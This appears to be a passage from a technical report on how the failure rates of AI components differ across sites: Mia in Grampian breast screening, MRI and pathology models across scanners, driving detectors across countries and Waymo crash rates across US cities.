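The Grampian team went on to use Mia in live screening. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) covers 10,889 women whose mammograms the service read between February and October 2023. Two people read every mammogram as usual. If they decided against a recall but Mia recommended one, senior readers reviewed the case. They reviewed 1,345 women this way and recalled 55, of whom 11 had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra review raised the number detected by 10.4%.

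The extra look on its own raised the recall rate by 11.3%. In its main scenario, the study also simulated Mia replacing the second reader whenever Mia and the first reader agreed that a woman need not return. This would have kept the recall rate about level (0.8% lower) and cut human readings by up to 31%.

These results are good, but because of the earlier findings, the team paused all hardware and software changes to the mammography machines during the study. The study therefore can't show how Mia would have performed after another upgrade. Kheiron recommended recalibrating before the study began, but time and governance constraints prevented this, so the team reused thresholds derived from the older Grampian data.

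Mia recommended a recall for 14.6% of the women, against 13.0% in the first evaluation. De Vries and colleagues suggest that natural variation or an earlier change in the machines' software, by then at version 1.10, may explain the increase. Mia had also been updated, from version 2 to version 3. The gap of 1.6 percentage points is too large to be due to chance in which women attended, but recall rates in the first evaluation had varied by more than that from month to month on the same software.

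The University of Glasgow's *Can AI support breast cancer screening?*, a summary of the project, describes a larger UK trial scheduled to start in autumn 2025. The trial is to include 660,000 women and several AI tools, so it should cover many more kinds of machine than Grampian has.

### The same product in seven other places

*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023) reports contrary evidence for the same product. The study ran Mia version 2.0 on 275,900 mammography cases from seven sites in the UK and Hungary, with machines from Hologic, GE, Siemens and IMS Giotto. The researchers simulated a service in which Mia replaced the second reader. For every manufacturer and every site, this service was at least non-inferior to two human readers on recall rate, cancer detection, sensitivity and specificity, meaning the data ruled out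 a relative loss of more than 10%.

Part of this stability comes from the people in the process. When Mia and the first reader disagreed, the simulation used the decision that human readers had made at the time, so most of Mia's false alarms did not lead to recalls. Instead they added work, as the share of cases that needed a third opinion rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. The relevant figures for the component itself are those for Mia alone, which had a sensitivity of 76.9% to 85.7% and a specificity of 89.2% to 96.1%. Across three makes of machine in the UK, specificity stayed between 89.2% and 89.9%.

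With thresholds set in advance, Mia gave false alarms to about 10% of healthy women at the UK sites and 48% in Grampian. One of the UK sites used Hologic machines, as Grampian did, so the make cannot be the explanation. The machine's model and software version are more likely causes, because Kheiron had previously calibrated Mia on an older Hologic model. The larger study's figures also cover up to ten years, so a sudden change on one machine lasting a few months would barely affect them. The two results are compatible because Mia works on many kinds of machine with a suitable threshold, but its manufacturer can't choose that threshold from the scanner's make alone.

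### MRI, where ranking can suffer

New thresholds would not help in one example from prostate MRI. *A Multi-Center, Multi-Vendor Study to Evaluate the Generalizability of a Radiomics Model* (Castillo, Starmans and colleagues, 2021) used scans of 107 patients from three Dutch centres, made on scanners from three manufacturers. Its models used radiomics, in which software measures the brightness, shape and texture of an outlined lesion, and a classifier used those measurements to separate high-grade from low-grade tumours. The team trained one model per centre and tested each on the other two centres.

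| Training centre | AUC at the same centre | AUC at the other two |
|---|---|---|
| A (29 patients) | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| B (38 patients) | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| C (40 patients) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.54 |

An AUC of 0.54 is barely better than guessing, and changing the decision threshold cannot fix this. The team also tried ComBat, a method that adjusts the measurements so that their statistics match between centres. This should have helped if the scanners had just shifted or stretched each measurement, but the mean external AUC was still only 0.56.

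The study does not show that the scanners were the cause. A different pathologist outlined and graded the tumours at each centre, so the reference labels may have differed too. The samples were also small, and the confidence interval for centre A's internal AUC runs from 0.58 to 0.92. The patients may also have been hard to classify, since all were already due to have the prostate removed. Two radiologists who scored the scans in the usual way got AUCs of 0.50 and 0.44 on a mixed test group. Other models have also performed poorly on patients from the same Dutch project. In *Classification of Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer on Multi-Parametric MRI*, a radiomics model had AUCs of 0.88 and 0.91 on two outside groups and 0.65 on the group from this project, and a deep-learning model had AUCs of 0.70, 0.73 and 0.44 on the same three groups.

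Larger datasets give smaller losses. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. The AUC fell by 0.05 on average when a model trained on one manufacturer's scanners or one scanning protocol was tested on scans from another. Staying with one manufacturer does not guarantee a smaller gap. In *Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system*, a model had an AUC of 0.87 on its home hospital's scans and 0.80 on scans from another hospital with the same make of scanner. The difference in AUC was not statistically significant, but with the threshold set to catch 90% of clinically significant cancers, specificity was 71% at the home hospital and 50% at the other.

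The effect depends on the type of scan. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) compares networks on matched and mismatched scanners. For breast MRI, a mismatch lowered the AUC from 0.836 to 0.764 in the GE experiments and made almost no difference in the Siemens ones (0.791 and 0.796). The results varied so much between repeated runs that even the GE drop is uncertain. On two CT datasets of head and neck cancer, the AUC was similar whether or not the scanners matched. One likely reason is that CT scanners report brightness on a physical scale fixed by air and water, while MRI scanners do not. Borra and colleagues nevertheless describe CT models as highly sensitive to the radiation dose, the timing of the contrast agent and the image reconstruction method.

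### One glass slide on several scanners

A pathology laboratory can scan the same glass slide on any number of scanners, so the tissue, the stain and the correct diagnosis stay the same. Nobody would do the equivalent with X-rays, because it would mean exposing a patient to radiation again for each machine.

Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, used 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital and five scanners from three manufacturers. They tested 14 networks, most of them foundation models, which are large networks that convert slide images into lists of numbers. They trained smaller models on a public American collection to predict tumour grade and the status of three routine biomarkers from these numbers.

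The AUCs stayed largely the same from scanner to scanner, but the predicted probabilities shifted systematically, so a probability of 0.5 meant different things on different machines. Thiringer and colleagues conclude that decision thresholds depend on the scanner. The same problem occurred in Grampian, but here differences between patients played no part. None of the 14 networks was reliably robust to the change of scanner, and neither size, amount of training data nor release date predicted which ones did better.

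In other tests the scanner mattered little:

- *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* gives AUCs of 0.870, 0.877 and 0.884 for a lung cancer biomarker on one health system's slides from three scanners. At two outside hospitals the AUCs were 0.772 and 0.808, so something other than the scanner probably caused that loss, although each hospital supplied fewer than 100 slides.
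- In *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*, a model that outlines tumours scored between 82.9% and 84.6% on five scanners, on a measure of overlap with the reference outline.
- Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology*, put 339 prostate biopsy slides from Iraqi Kurdistan through three scanners, one of them a cheap compact model. The grades that each AI model gave on different scanners agreed closely, with a weighted kappa above 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

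The Kurdistan result is the most interesting of these because a grade is a final output, so a threshold shift should alter it. The training data may explain the result. Muhammad Ali and colleagues trained their models for this one task on 51,247 Swedish and Norwegian slides, while the smaller models in the Stockholm experiment were trained on data from at most 825 patients. The measure, weighted kappa, also penalises a disagreement of one grade only lightly.

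Some models lose accuracy when the scanner changes. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* covers classifiers for 14 diagnoses, sarcomas and tumours that resemble them, trained on slides from one scanner and tested on slides from another. Four of the underlying networks lost noticeable accuracy, and two, TITAN and UNI-v2, did not. The largest loss comes from an older study, *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021), of models that look for dividing cells in breast tumours. Their F1 score, which combines the share of dividing cells found with the share of detections that are right, averaged 0.683 when the training images came from the same scanner and 0.325 when they came from one different scanner. Accuracy and F1 both depend on a threshold, so neither result shows how much of the loss recalibration could have recovered.

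Developers are trying to build networks whose results don't depend on the scanner. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) proposes an extra training objective for the task-specific stage, and Kleppe (2026) also adds robustness terms to the training. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) adjusts the foundation model itself. Its training images show the same places in the tissue under many combinations of scanner and stain, and the network learns to give matching places similar numbers. On an index of robustness between medical centres, where 1 is best, the scores of seven foundation models rose from 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91. The researchers had also used that index to choose when to stop training, which inflates the gain. Calibration got worse for several of the models on a separate benchmark, which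 matters because a fixed threshold relies on calibration.

### Same patients, new operational profile

Mia's operational profile depends on the machine that makes the image as well as on the woman being screened. When a Grampian machine received software version 1.8, F in the pfd formula stayed the same because Mia had not changed, but P changed between one working day and the next. All test images from before the update therefore came from a profile that the machine no longer had.

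A software update can leave the case mix, including the women's ages and the share with cancer, unchanged while changing the failure rates within each class, as at the invented hospital C. Four of the screening service's five machines received the upgrade on different dates, and the fifth, a mobile unit, did not receive it during the study. For a time, the service therefore had two profiles, in proportions that changed with each installation.

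Freezing the equipment, as the team did in 2023, keeps the profile constant for some months, but machines eventually need updates or replacement. The alternative is to monitor the share of women the model flags, which a hospital can count without knowing who has cancer. A threshold shift changes this share quickly. Out of 100 women, Mia would have flagged about 11 before the upgrade and about 31 after it, a difference far beyond chance. A shift in the other direction is easier to misread. If all scores in the invented example fell by 10 points, the share of women flagged would drop from 7.5% to 1.3%, which might look like an improvement even though sensitivity would fall from 93% to 69%.

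A loss of ranking ability takes much longer to find, because measuring it requires knowing which women had cancer. Grampian screened about 10,000 women on upgraded machines and found 66 cancers. If a model caught 59 of the 66, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 80% to 96%. Recalibration also needs confirmed cancers, and the Grampian researchers expected that many centres would struggle to collect enough of them or lack the expertise to adjust a threshold. They suggested a national framework with representative datasets for setting thresholds.

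## How much do perception and driving safety vary between cities and countries?

A car that moves to another city keeps its sensors but meets different streets, vehicles, weather and driving habits. Some researchers measure the effect by training models on recordings from one place and testing them on recordings from another. Others compare the crashes of driverless taxis in each city with those of human drivers there. The first method tests learned components, while crash counts describe the whole vehicle and depend partly on how other road users behave.

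### Five datasets and one detector

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) used five public driving datasets, each containing camera images and lidar scans, which use laser beams to measure distances and produce a cloud of points. KITTI comes from around Karlsruhe in Germany, Argoverse from Miami and Pittsburgh, nuScenes from Boston and Singapore, the Lyft data from around Palo Alto in California, and the Waymo data from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. They trained a lidar-based detector, PointRCNN, separately on each dataset and tested each of the five resulting models on every dataset.

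The detector draws a three-dimensional box around each car. The team scored it by average precision (AP), which summarises from 0 to 100 how well a detector finds objects without false alarms. A box counted as correct only if its overlap with the reference box was above 0.7, where overlap is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. The table gives AP for easy cars, those unobstructed and within 30 metres.

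| Trained on | Tested on KITTI | Argoverse | nuScenes | Lyft | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 82.5 | 27.7 | 13.3 | 51.8 | 11.9 |
| Argoverse | 33.9 | 57.8 | 21.8 | 67.4 | 40.2 |
| nuScenes | 13.4 | 21.8 | 38.1 | 38.2 | 36.7 |
| Lyft | 39.4 | 45.8 | 23.9 | 87.3 | 64.7 |
| Waymo | 13.1 | 42.6 | 21.6 | 74.5 | 85.3 |

The detector trained in Germany scored 11.9 on Waymo's American data, where the one trained on that data scored 85.3. In the opposite direction, the score fell from 82.5 to 13.1. Losses were also large within the United States. The Argoverse detector, trained in two American cities, scored less than half as much on the Waymo data as the Waymo detector. Detectors moved between the Lyft data, collected in Palo Alto, and the Waymo data, collected partly in neighboring Mountain View, lost 13 points one way and 21 the other.

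Part of the reason is that the sensors changed along with the place. Waymo's cars carried five lidars and the nuScenes cars a single one with 32 beams, so an average car in the Waymo data has ten times as many lidar points on it as one in nuScenes. The detector trained on nuScenes scored as well on the Lyft and Waymo data as on nuScenes, from which Wang and colleagues infer that sensor quality matters more in testing than in training. Weather and time of day also differ, since KITTI and Lyft contain no rain or darkness, while nuScenes and Waymo contain both. The losses in the table therefore cannot be attributed to geography alone.

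### Car size as the main cause

When Wang and colleagues lowered the overlap requirement below 0.4, the detectors trained elsewhere did about as well on the German data as the one trained there. The detectors trained elsewhere had been finding the cars but drawing boxes of the wrong size, because they had learned the typical car size in their training data. Of the five collections, KITTI has the smallest cars and Waymo the largest. Wang and colleagues point out that the best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup truck about 5 metres long, and in Germany a compact car of about 4 metres.

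An overlap threshold of 0.7 is strict in three dimensions. If a predicted box has exactly the right centre but is 12% too small in length, width and height, its overlap with the true box is 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.68, so the detector has failed on that car.

The team tried several corrections. The table gives the AP for easy cars in both directions between the German and Waymo data.

| Correction | KITTI detector on Waymo data | Waymo detector on KITTI data |
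|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Add the average size difference to every predicted box | 16.2 | 3.9 |
| Rescale the cars in the training data and train further | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| Train further on ten labelled scenes from the new place | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| Give every detected car its true size | 77.1 | 78.2 |
| Train on the new place's data from the start | 85.3 | 82.5 |

Giving each car its true size shows how much of the loss comes from size, and on the Waymo data it recovers 65 of the 73 lost points. It can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the true sizes in advance. Rescaling, which can be used, enlarges the cars in the German training scenes, including the lidar points on them, until their average size matches that of American cars, and training then continues. This recovered 41 of the 73 points without any labelled scenes from the new place. It needs only the average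 height, width and length of cars there, which vehicle registration or sales records could supply, although the main experiments took them from the datasets.

Adding the average difference directly to the predicted boxes helped much less, and made the Waymo detector worse. The detector already adjusts its boxes a little to the cars it sees, so the addition can overshoot. But when height is ignored and the boxes are compared from above, the addition raised the German detector's score on the Waymo data from 45.2 to 86.1, close to the 90.1 of the detector trained on that data.

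These are differences in the within-class failure rate. Both countries have the same demand class, unobstructed cars within 30 metres, but the cars in that class differ. The cause is unusually easy to measure, whereas the reviews of medical imaging models found no published fact that predicted how much performance a model would lose at a given hospital. The measured difference between Germany and the United States also depends on how failure is defined, and most of it would disappear if an overlap of 0.4 counted as a correct detection. A box that is 12% too small may matter for a car squeezing past a parked truck but hardly at all for one braking behind it.

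### From Singapore to Boston

The nuScenes dataset allows a cleaner comparison because its cars carried the same sensors in Boston and Singapore. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CityGen*, trained models on recordings from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, and tested them in Boston, where it drives on the right. They compared these with models of the same design trained on both cities. The models use cameras to detect objects, label which parts of the scene are, for example, road (segmentation), and plan the car's path for the next few seconds.

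| Task | Measure | Trained on both cities | Trained on Singapore only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | AP averaged over object types | 16.45 | 10.18 | −38% |
| Segmentation | Overlap with the reference labels | 76.01 | 43.47 | −43% |
| Planning | Average distance from the recorded path | 0.871 m | 1.045 m | +20% |
| Planning | Collision rate | 0.373% | 0.442% | +18% |

Segmentation declined the most and planning the least. The comparison is not quite fair to the Singapore models, which had 12,435 training samples while the others had 28,130. In a separate experiment, Qian and colleagues halved the real training data for their own improved method. Detection fell by only 4%, but the planner's distance from the recorded path grew by 13%. This suggests that the amount of data could explain much of the planning gap but little of the detection gap. The detectors were also weak to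 begin with, and the results have no confidence intervals.

CityGen generates artificial training images by keeping the road layout and object positions from labelled scenes and redrawing them in the visual style of Boston, which it learns from unlabelled video. When the Singapore detector was trained on these images first, its score rose from 10.18 to 13.06, closing a little under half of the gap. When the generator used descriptions of Singapore instead, the score was 11.24. Part of the loss therefore comes from how a city looks, such as its buildings, plants and light. Segmentation recovered less than a quarter of its loss, which may mean that road layout matters more for that task.

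### Why planning scores can look stable

The nuScenes benchmark hides planning errors, which one might expect to be larger because a planner depends on the perception stage. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* that the planner does not control the recorded car. After a bad plan, the car is still where the human driver put it, so the next plan starts from a good position. On a real road the errors could build up.

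The nuScenes recordings also consist mostly of simple events, with few rare, safety-critical ones (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025, *RoCA*). In simple scenes, a planner can come close to the human path by carrying on as before, even if its perception has become worse. The collision rates in the table are too noisy to rank cities or models. They differ by 0.07 percentage points, and they moved in no consistent direction when Qian and colleagues reduced the training data (0.350% with all of it, 0.333% with half and 0.367% with a fifth).

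Yasarla and colleagues say that few studies have examined how end-to-end systems, which use one trained model to plan a path from camera images, perform in a new city. Their method compares each new scene with a learned set of typical scenes whose paths are known, and they report that it improves planning in unfamiliar cities.

Fang and colleagues let the planner adjust itself while driving. Their method changes an average of 0.11% of the model's parameters, based on how confident the perception stage is and whether the car ended up where the planner predicted. Under simulated fog, noise and similar disturbances, it recovered an average of 36% of the lost path accuracy and removed an average of 30% of the increase in collisions. The tests varied image quality but not the city. The pfd formula describes a frozen program, so it would not fit a planner that adapts in this way, because F would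 change on the road.

### Driverless taxis in four American cities

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat and publishes how many miles they drive in each city. The best independent analysis of their crashes comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Its July 2026 preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compared Waymo with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024.

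Crash records for automated vehicles and human drivers are hard to compare. During those years, federal rules required operators of automated vehicles to report any physical contact, including a car scraping its underside on a driveway, while people fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers began with 977 separate incidents from all operators. They removed those that took place off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash, and two with no usable description, which left 736. They then judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents. Waymo's driverless cars, which had covered about 50 million miles, were involved in 64 of these.

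The human baseline is 901,525 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles. It leaves out motorways, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −84% to −66% |
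| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −58% to −4% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −89% to −37% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% | −87% to +274% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | −75% to −60% |

Teoh and colleagues give an interval for all four cities together but none for single cities. The city intervals in the table follow from the crash counts, assuming that crashes occur independently and that the human rates are exact. The Austin figure carries almost no information. Human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes in the same number of miles, and Waymo had two. (The paper itself puts the difference at 3%, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the press release, at 4%. The gap is a matter of rounding.)

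Waymo's crash reduction relative to human drivers appears to differ greatly between San Francisco and Phoenix, but the vehicles account for little of the difference. Waymo's own crash rate was 42% higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, and with 25 and 31 crashes, that difference could easily be chance. The human crash rate was almost twice as high in Phoenix as in San Francisco. If San Francisco's human drivers had crashed as often as Phoenix's, Waymo's 1.56 crashes per million miles would have been a 66% reduction instead of 35%.

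Some of the difference between the human crash rates comes from reporting rules. The threshold for reporting property damage to the police was $300 in Arizona and $1,000 in California and Texas, so Phoenix records more minor crashes. For crashes with injuries, which depend less on that threshold, Waymo's rate was about 81% below the human rate in Phoenix and 76% below it in San Francisco, but these figures are based on only seven and five Waymo crashes respectively.

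The overall reduction also depends on the answers to the "reasonable person" question. Of the 64 crashes, the researchers were confident that 25 would have gone to the police and classed the other 39 as "maybe". Counting only the 25 would make the overall reduction 88%. They also argue that their count is generous to human drivers, because police were involved in only 68% of the incidents that they judged reportable. But police were also involved in 42% of the "maybe" incidents and 16% of the much larger group judged not reportable. In total, police were involved in about 180 incidents, slightly more than the 159 that the researchers counted. Police may be more likely to attend a crash when the car has no driver.

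### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a comparison that runs to June 2026 and covers 271.3 million driverless miles, more than five times as many as the IIHS study. It counts crashes with any reported injury and crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle. The table shows both per million miles.

| City | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes, Waymo | Injury crashes, human | Difference | Airbag crashes, Waymo | Airbag crashes, human | Difference |
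|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | 0.30 | 1.32 | −77% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | 0.32 | 1.93 | −84% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | 0.28 | 1.23 | −77% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | 0.24 | 2.32 | −90% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | 0.23 | 2.77 | −92% |

San Francisco shows the largest reduction in injury crashes here, although the IIHS study found its smallest clear advantage there. Austin has gone from no advantage to one of the largest, and its figure is now based on 38 times as many miles. San Francisco's result changed mostly because the baseline is different. Waymo's human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the IIHS figure of 1.27.

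Several choices produce this gap. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate by a factor of about 1.5. In Phoenix, this correction would account for the difference between Waymo's baseline and the IIHS study's. In San Francisco, a factor of about 3.6 remains after it. The IIHS baseline covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. Waymo uses crash data from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and dense neighbourhoods have more crashes. This matches Waymo's driving better, but it comes from the company whose cars are being compared. The IIHS researchers accept the mismatch because urban area boundaries are simple to define.

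Waymo's crash rates vary less between cities than human drivers' rates do. For injury crashes, the highest city rate is 3.4 times the lowest for human drivers and 1.7 times the lowest for Waymo. Multiplying the Waymo rates by the miles driven gives 52 injury crashes in Phoenix, 55 in San Francisco, 58 in Los Angeles, 11 in Austin and 7 in Atlanta. If the true rate were the same in all five cities, chance would produce differences at least this large about 18% of the time. The data are therefore compatible with one crash rate in all five cities, and also with a moderately higher rate in Los Angeles.

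That is the best evidence so far that a driving system can perform similarly in several cities, but the range of places is narrow. All five cities are in the United States, where traffic drives on the right, and Waymo notes that none has appreciable snow. Waymo also chose the cities and streets. The figures combine many software releases, and early miles came mainly from Phoenix, so differences between cities could partly reflect differences between software versions.

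### The human baseline changes too

A percentage reduction in crashes depends on the human crash rate used for comparison, which varies widely by place. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal*, a summary of two studies by its researchers, human drivers on surface streets (all roads except motorways) were involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often in Memphis as in Boston. A vehicle that had fatal crashes at the national average rate everywhere would look about three times as dangerous as a human driver in Boston and about three times as safe as one in Memphis.

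The same happens with the figures in the last table. If Waymo's cars had their overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in every city, the reduction would be 90% in San Francisco and 66% in Phoenix, with no difference in how the cars drove.

Motorways show a similar spread. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo study that used public crash and mileage records for 2023, found 2.4 injury crashes per million motorway miles for human drivers in Atlanta and 0.7 in Phoenix. It concludes that safety evaluations need a benchmark for each location. Such benchmarks depend on mileage estimates. In the IIHS data, the number of human crashes in Phoenix barely changed between 2023 and 2024, but the official estimate of miles driven fell by 18%, so the human crash rate rose from 4.56 to 5.55 per million miles. In San Francisco, the estimated mileage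 rose by 29% and the crash rate fell from 2.72 to 2.03. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in how the states report mileage. They found that it did not substantially affect their conclusions, but it is enough to move a city's percentage by several points.

Crash rates also vary with the time of day. In the four cities Waymo studied, human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were 2 to 5 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.5 to 6 times on weekends. These hours make up 1.5% of human mileage, so they barely affect a whole-day average. Waymo's taxis drive about four times as large a share of their miles overnight. By Waymo's count, its taxis had 359 fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles than a baseline matched for place, day and hour, and 53% of the difference arose between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

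The IIHS baseline has no such adjustment, which probably makes Waymo look worse than it should. In that study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Differences in roads could instead make Waymo look better than it should, since 48% of its crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Without mileage for each type of road and hour, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

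### Crash rates and the perception component

A low crash rate in a city is good evidence about the vehicle there but weak evidence about its detector, because the same crash rate is compatible with a very wide range of detector pfds. In the IIHS study, Waymo had one police-reportable crash per 780,000 driverless miles. At an average of 20 mph and ten camera frames a second, that is about 1.4 billion frames. A detector that failed on one frame in 1,000 would fail about 1.4 million times between crashes. Most of these failures would do no harm, because the car sees the same object again a tenth of a second later, has other sensors, and may have no reason to go near the object.

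A detector could also become worse in a new city without causing more crashes. The car might slow down more often, brake for objects that are not there, or contact a human agent for help, as Waymo's cars can in confusing situations. Crash figures leave out these calls. Conversely, more reckless human drivers in a new city would raise the crash rate even if perception were perfect. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor in only 5 of the 64 crashes, and possibly in another 5.

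The type of crash is a little more informative. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types for automated and human drivers, which doesn't require mileage data and so can include operators that publish none. It used a language model to classify crashes from the operators' descriptions, and reports a difference only if it held under several definitions of a reportable crash. The share of single-vehicle crashes among driverless cars was between 0.19 and 0.56 times the share among human drivers. In rear-end crashes serious enough to count, the automated car hit another vehicle about 0.12 times for each time it was hit, compared with 1 for human drivers.

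Both results are equally consistent with a perception system that reliably detects obstacles ahead, with cautious planning, and with the absence of drunk or distracted driving. Jang's data are also less diverse than the method allows. Under the stricter definition of driverless operation, 455 of the 456 crashes involved Waymo cars, and the wider definition mainly adds crashes involving Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023.

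Another weakness of injury figures is that an empty taxi has nobody inside to hurt. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS study's 64 crashes were empty. Jang found that 28% of driverless crashes above a severity threshold caused an injury, compared with 66% of human-driven ones. The share was 44% when the driverless car had someone in it, so empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap. Counting airbag crashes avoids this problem, since Waymo's airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and Waymo's advantage is about as large on that measure.

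Minor crashes may also be a poor guide to severe ones. Scanlon and colleagues found that single-vehicle crashes, head-on crashes and collisions with pedestrians and cyclists make up a larger share of fatal crashes than of minor ones. A missed detection probably matters most in these crashes, which are still too rare to compare between cities. Across all four cities in the IIHS study, driverless Waymo cars had four single-vehicle crashes, three reportable crashes with cyclists and one with a pedestrian. Their cyclist crash rate was 1.19 times the human rate, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's larger dataset contains seven injury crashes with pedestrians and nine with cyclists in 271 million miles. These counts are 93% and 86% below its human benchmark, but they average only one or two crashes of each type per city across five cities.

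## Do these findings show that no single operational profile exists?

The variation between hospitals, scanners and cities suggests an argument against certifying a learned component with one failure probability. The argument has four premises:

1. Inputs are distributed differently at different sites.
2. The component's pfd therefore differs between sites, by more than sampling error.
3. A certificate states one failure probability against one distribution.
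4. Any pooled profile, which mixes the profiles of several sites, depends on weights that somebody chooses and that change as the component spreads to new places.

If all four premises hold, no single profile yields a number that is right at every site. The main reason is that the pfd differs between sites, so one figure cannot be exactly right for all of them. The premise about certificates rules out handling this difference with another kind of claim, and the premise about pooling rules out settling for an average.

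### Different inputs do not guarantee different failure rates

Hardly anyone would dispute that inputs differ between hospitals. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries. The mean age of patients at the nine largest centres ranged from 43 to 56, and 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. The evidence from X-rays is even stronger, because Zech and colleagues' network could tell two institutions' images apart almost without error, which is possible only if the two profiles put almost all their probability on different images.

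The word "therefore" in the premise about failure rates is too strong, however. By the pfd formula, the gap between two hospitals A and B is

pfd(A) − pfd(B) = Σ [P_A(x) − P_B(x)] × F(x)

This sum can be zero even if the two profiles assign a different probability to every image, because the component may fail equally often on both sets. *Validation of prediction models* analyses patients admitted with heart failure and finds that the effect of each risk factor on the chance of death barely changed between hospitals or periods, although the overall death rate varied substantially. A hospital in that study could keep the model's formula and correct its baseline risk.

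Only measured failure rates can show whether the pfd differs, and most published comparisons of sites do not contain any.

### AUC and average precision are not failure probabilities

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. In use, a component scores one patient at a time rather than comparing pairs, and it fails if the score falls on the wrong side of the decision threshold.

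The same pair of error rates is compatible with a wide range of AUCs. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the pfd is 10% whatever the share of diseased patients, yet the AUC can lie anywhere between 0.81 (sensitivity times specificity) and 0.99 (1 minus the product of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate). Its position in this range depends on how the scores are ordered on each side of the threshold, which doesn't affect how patients are classified. The AUC could therefore drop by 0.18 between two hospitals with identical pfds. A threshold shift changes the pfd but not the AUC.

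A real drop in AUC from one site to another means that the scores within the diseased or the healthy class are distributed differently, because AUC does not depend on how common the disease is. Error rates then differ at some threshold, but not necessarily at the one in use.

Reviewers who need failure counts have to discard results reported only as an AUC. *Noninvasive microbiota-based diagnostic models for pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma*, a review of tests that use bacteria to detect cancer, left ten of its 21 entries out of its accuracy estimate because they reported only an AUC.

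AP, the usual score for driving detectors, is even less like a pfd. It combines the share of objects found with precision, the share of detections that are right. Precision depends on how crowded the streets are. A detector that finds 80% of cars and raises one false alarm per frame has a precision of 89% in a city with ten cars per frame, because 8 of its 9 detections are right. In a city with two cars per frame, its precision is 62%, although it behaves the same way. AP also ignores how the misses are spread over frames. A hundred missed cars in 1,000 frames could mean one miss in each of 100 frames or ten in each of 10. If any miss makes a frame a failure, the pfd is 10% in the first case and 1% in the second.

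### What the measured failure rates support

Small test sets can produce apparent differences between sites, but they can also hide real ones. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that an external validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group, usually the patients with the disease. Zech and colleagues' test at Indiana had 39. Even a study that follows the rule will often overlook moderate differences. If a detector truly misses 14% of fractures at one hospital and 20% at another, its miss rate is 43% higher at the second. With 150 fractures tested at each, a standard significance test would find the difference only about three times in ten. In tests of this size, a finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the detector performs equally well at both hospitals.

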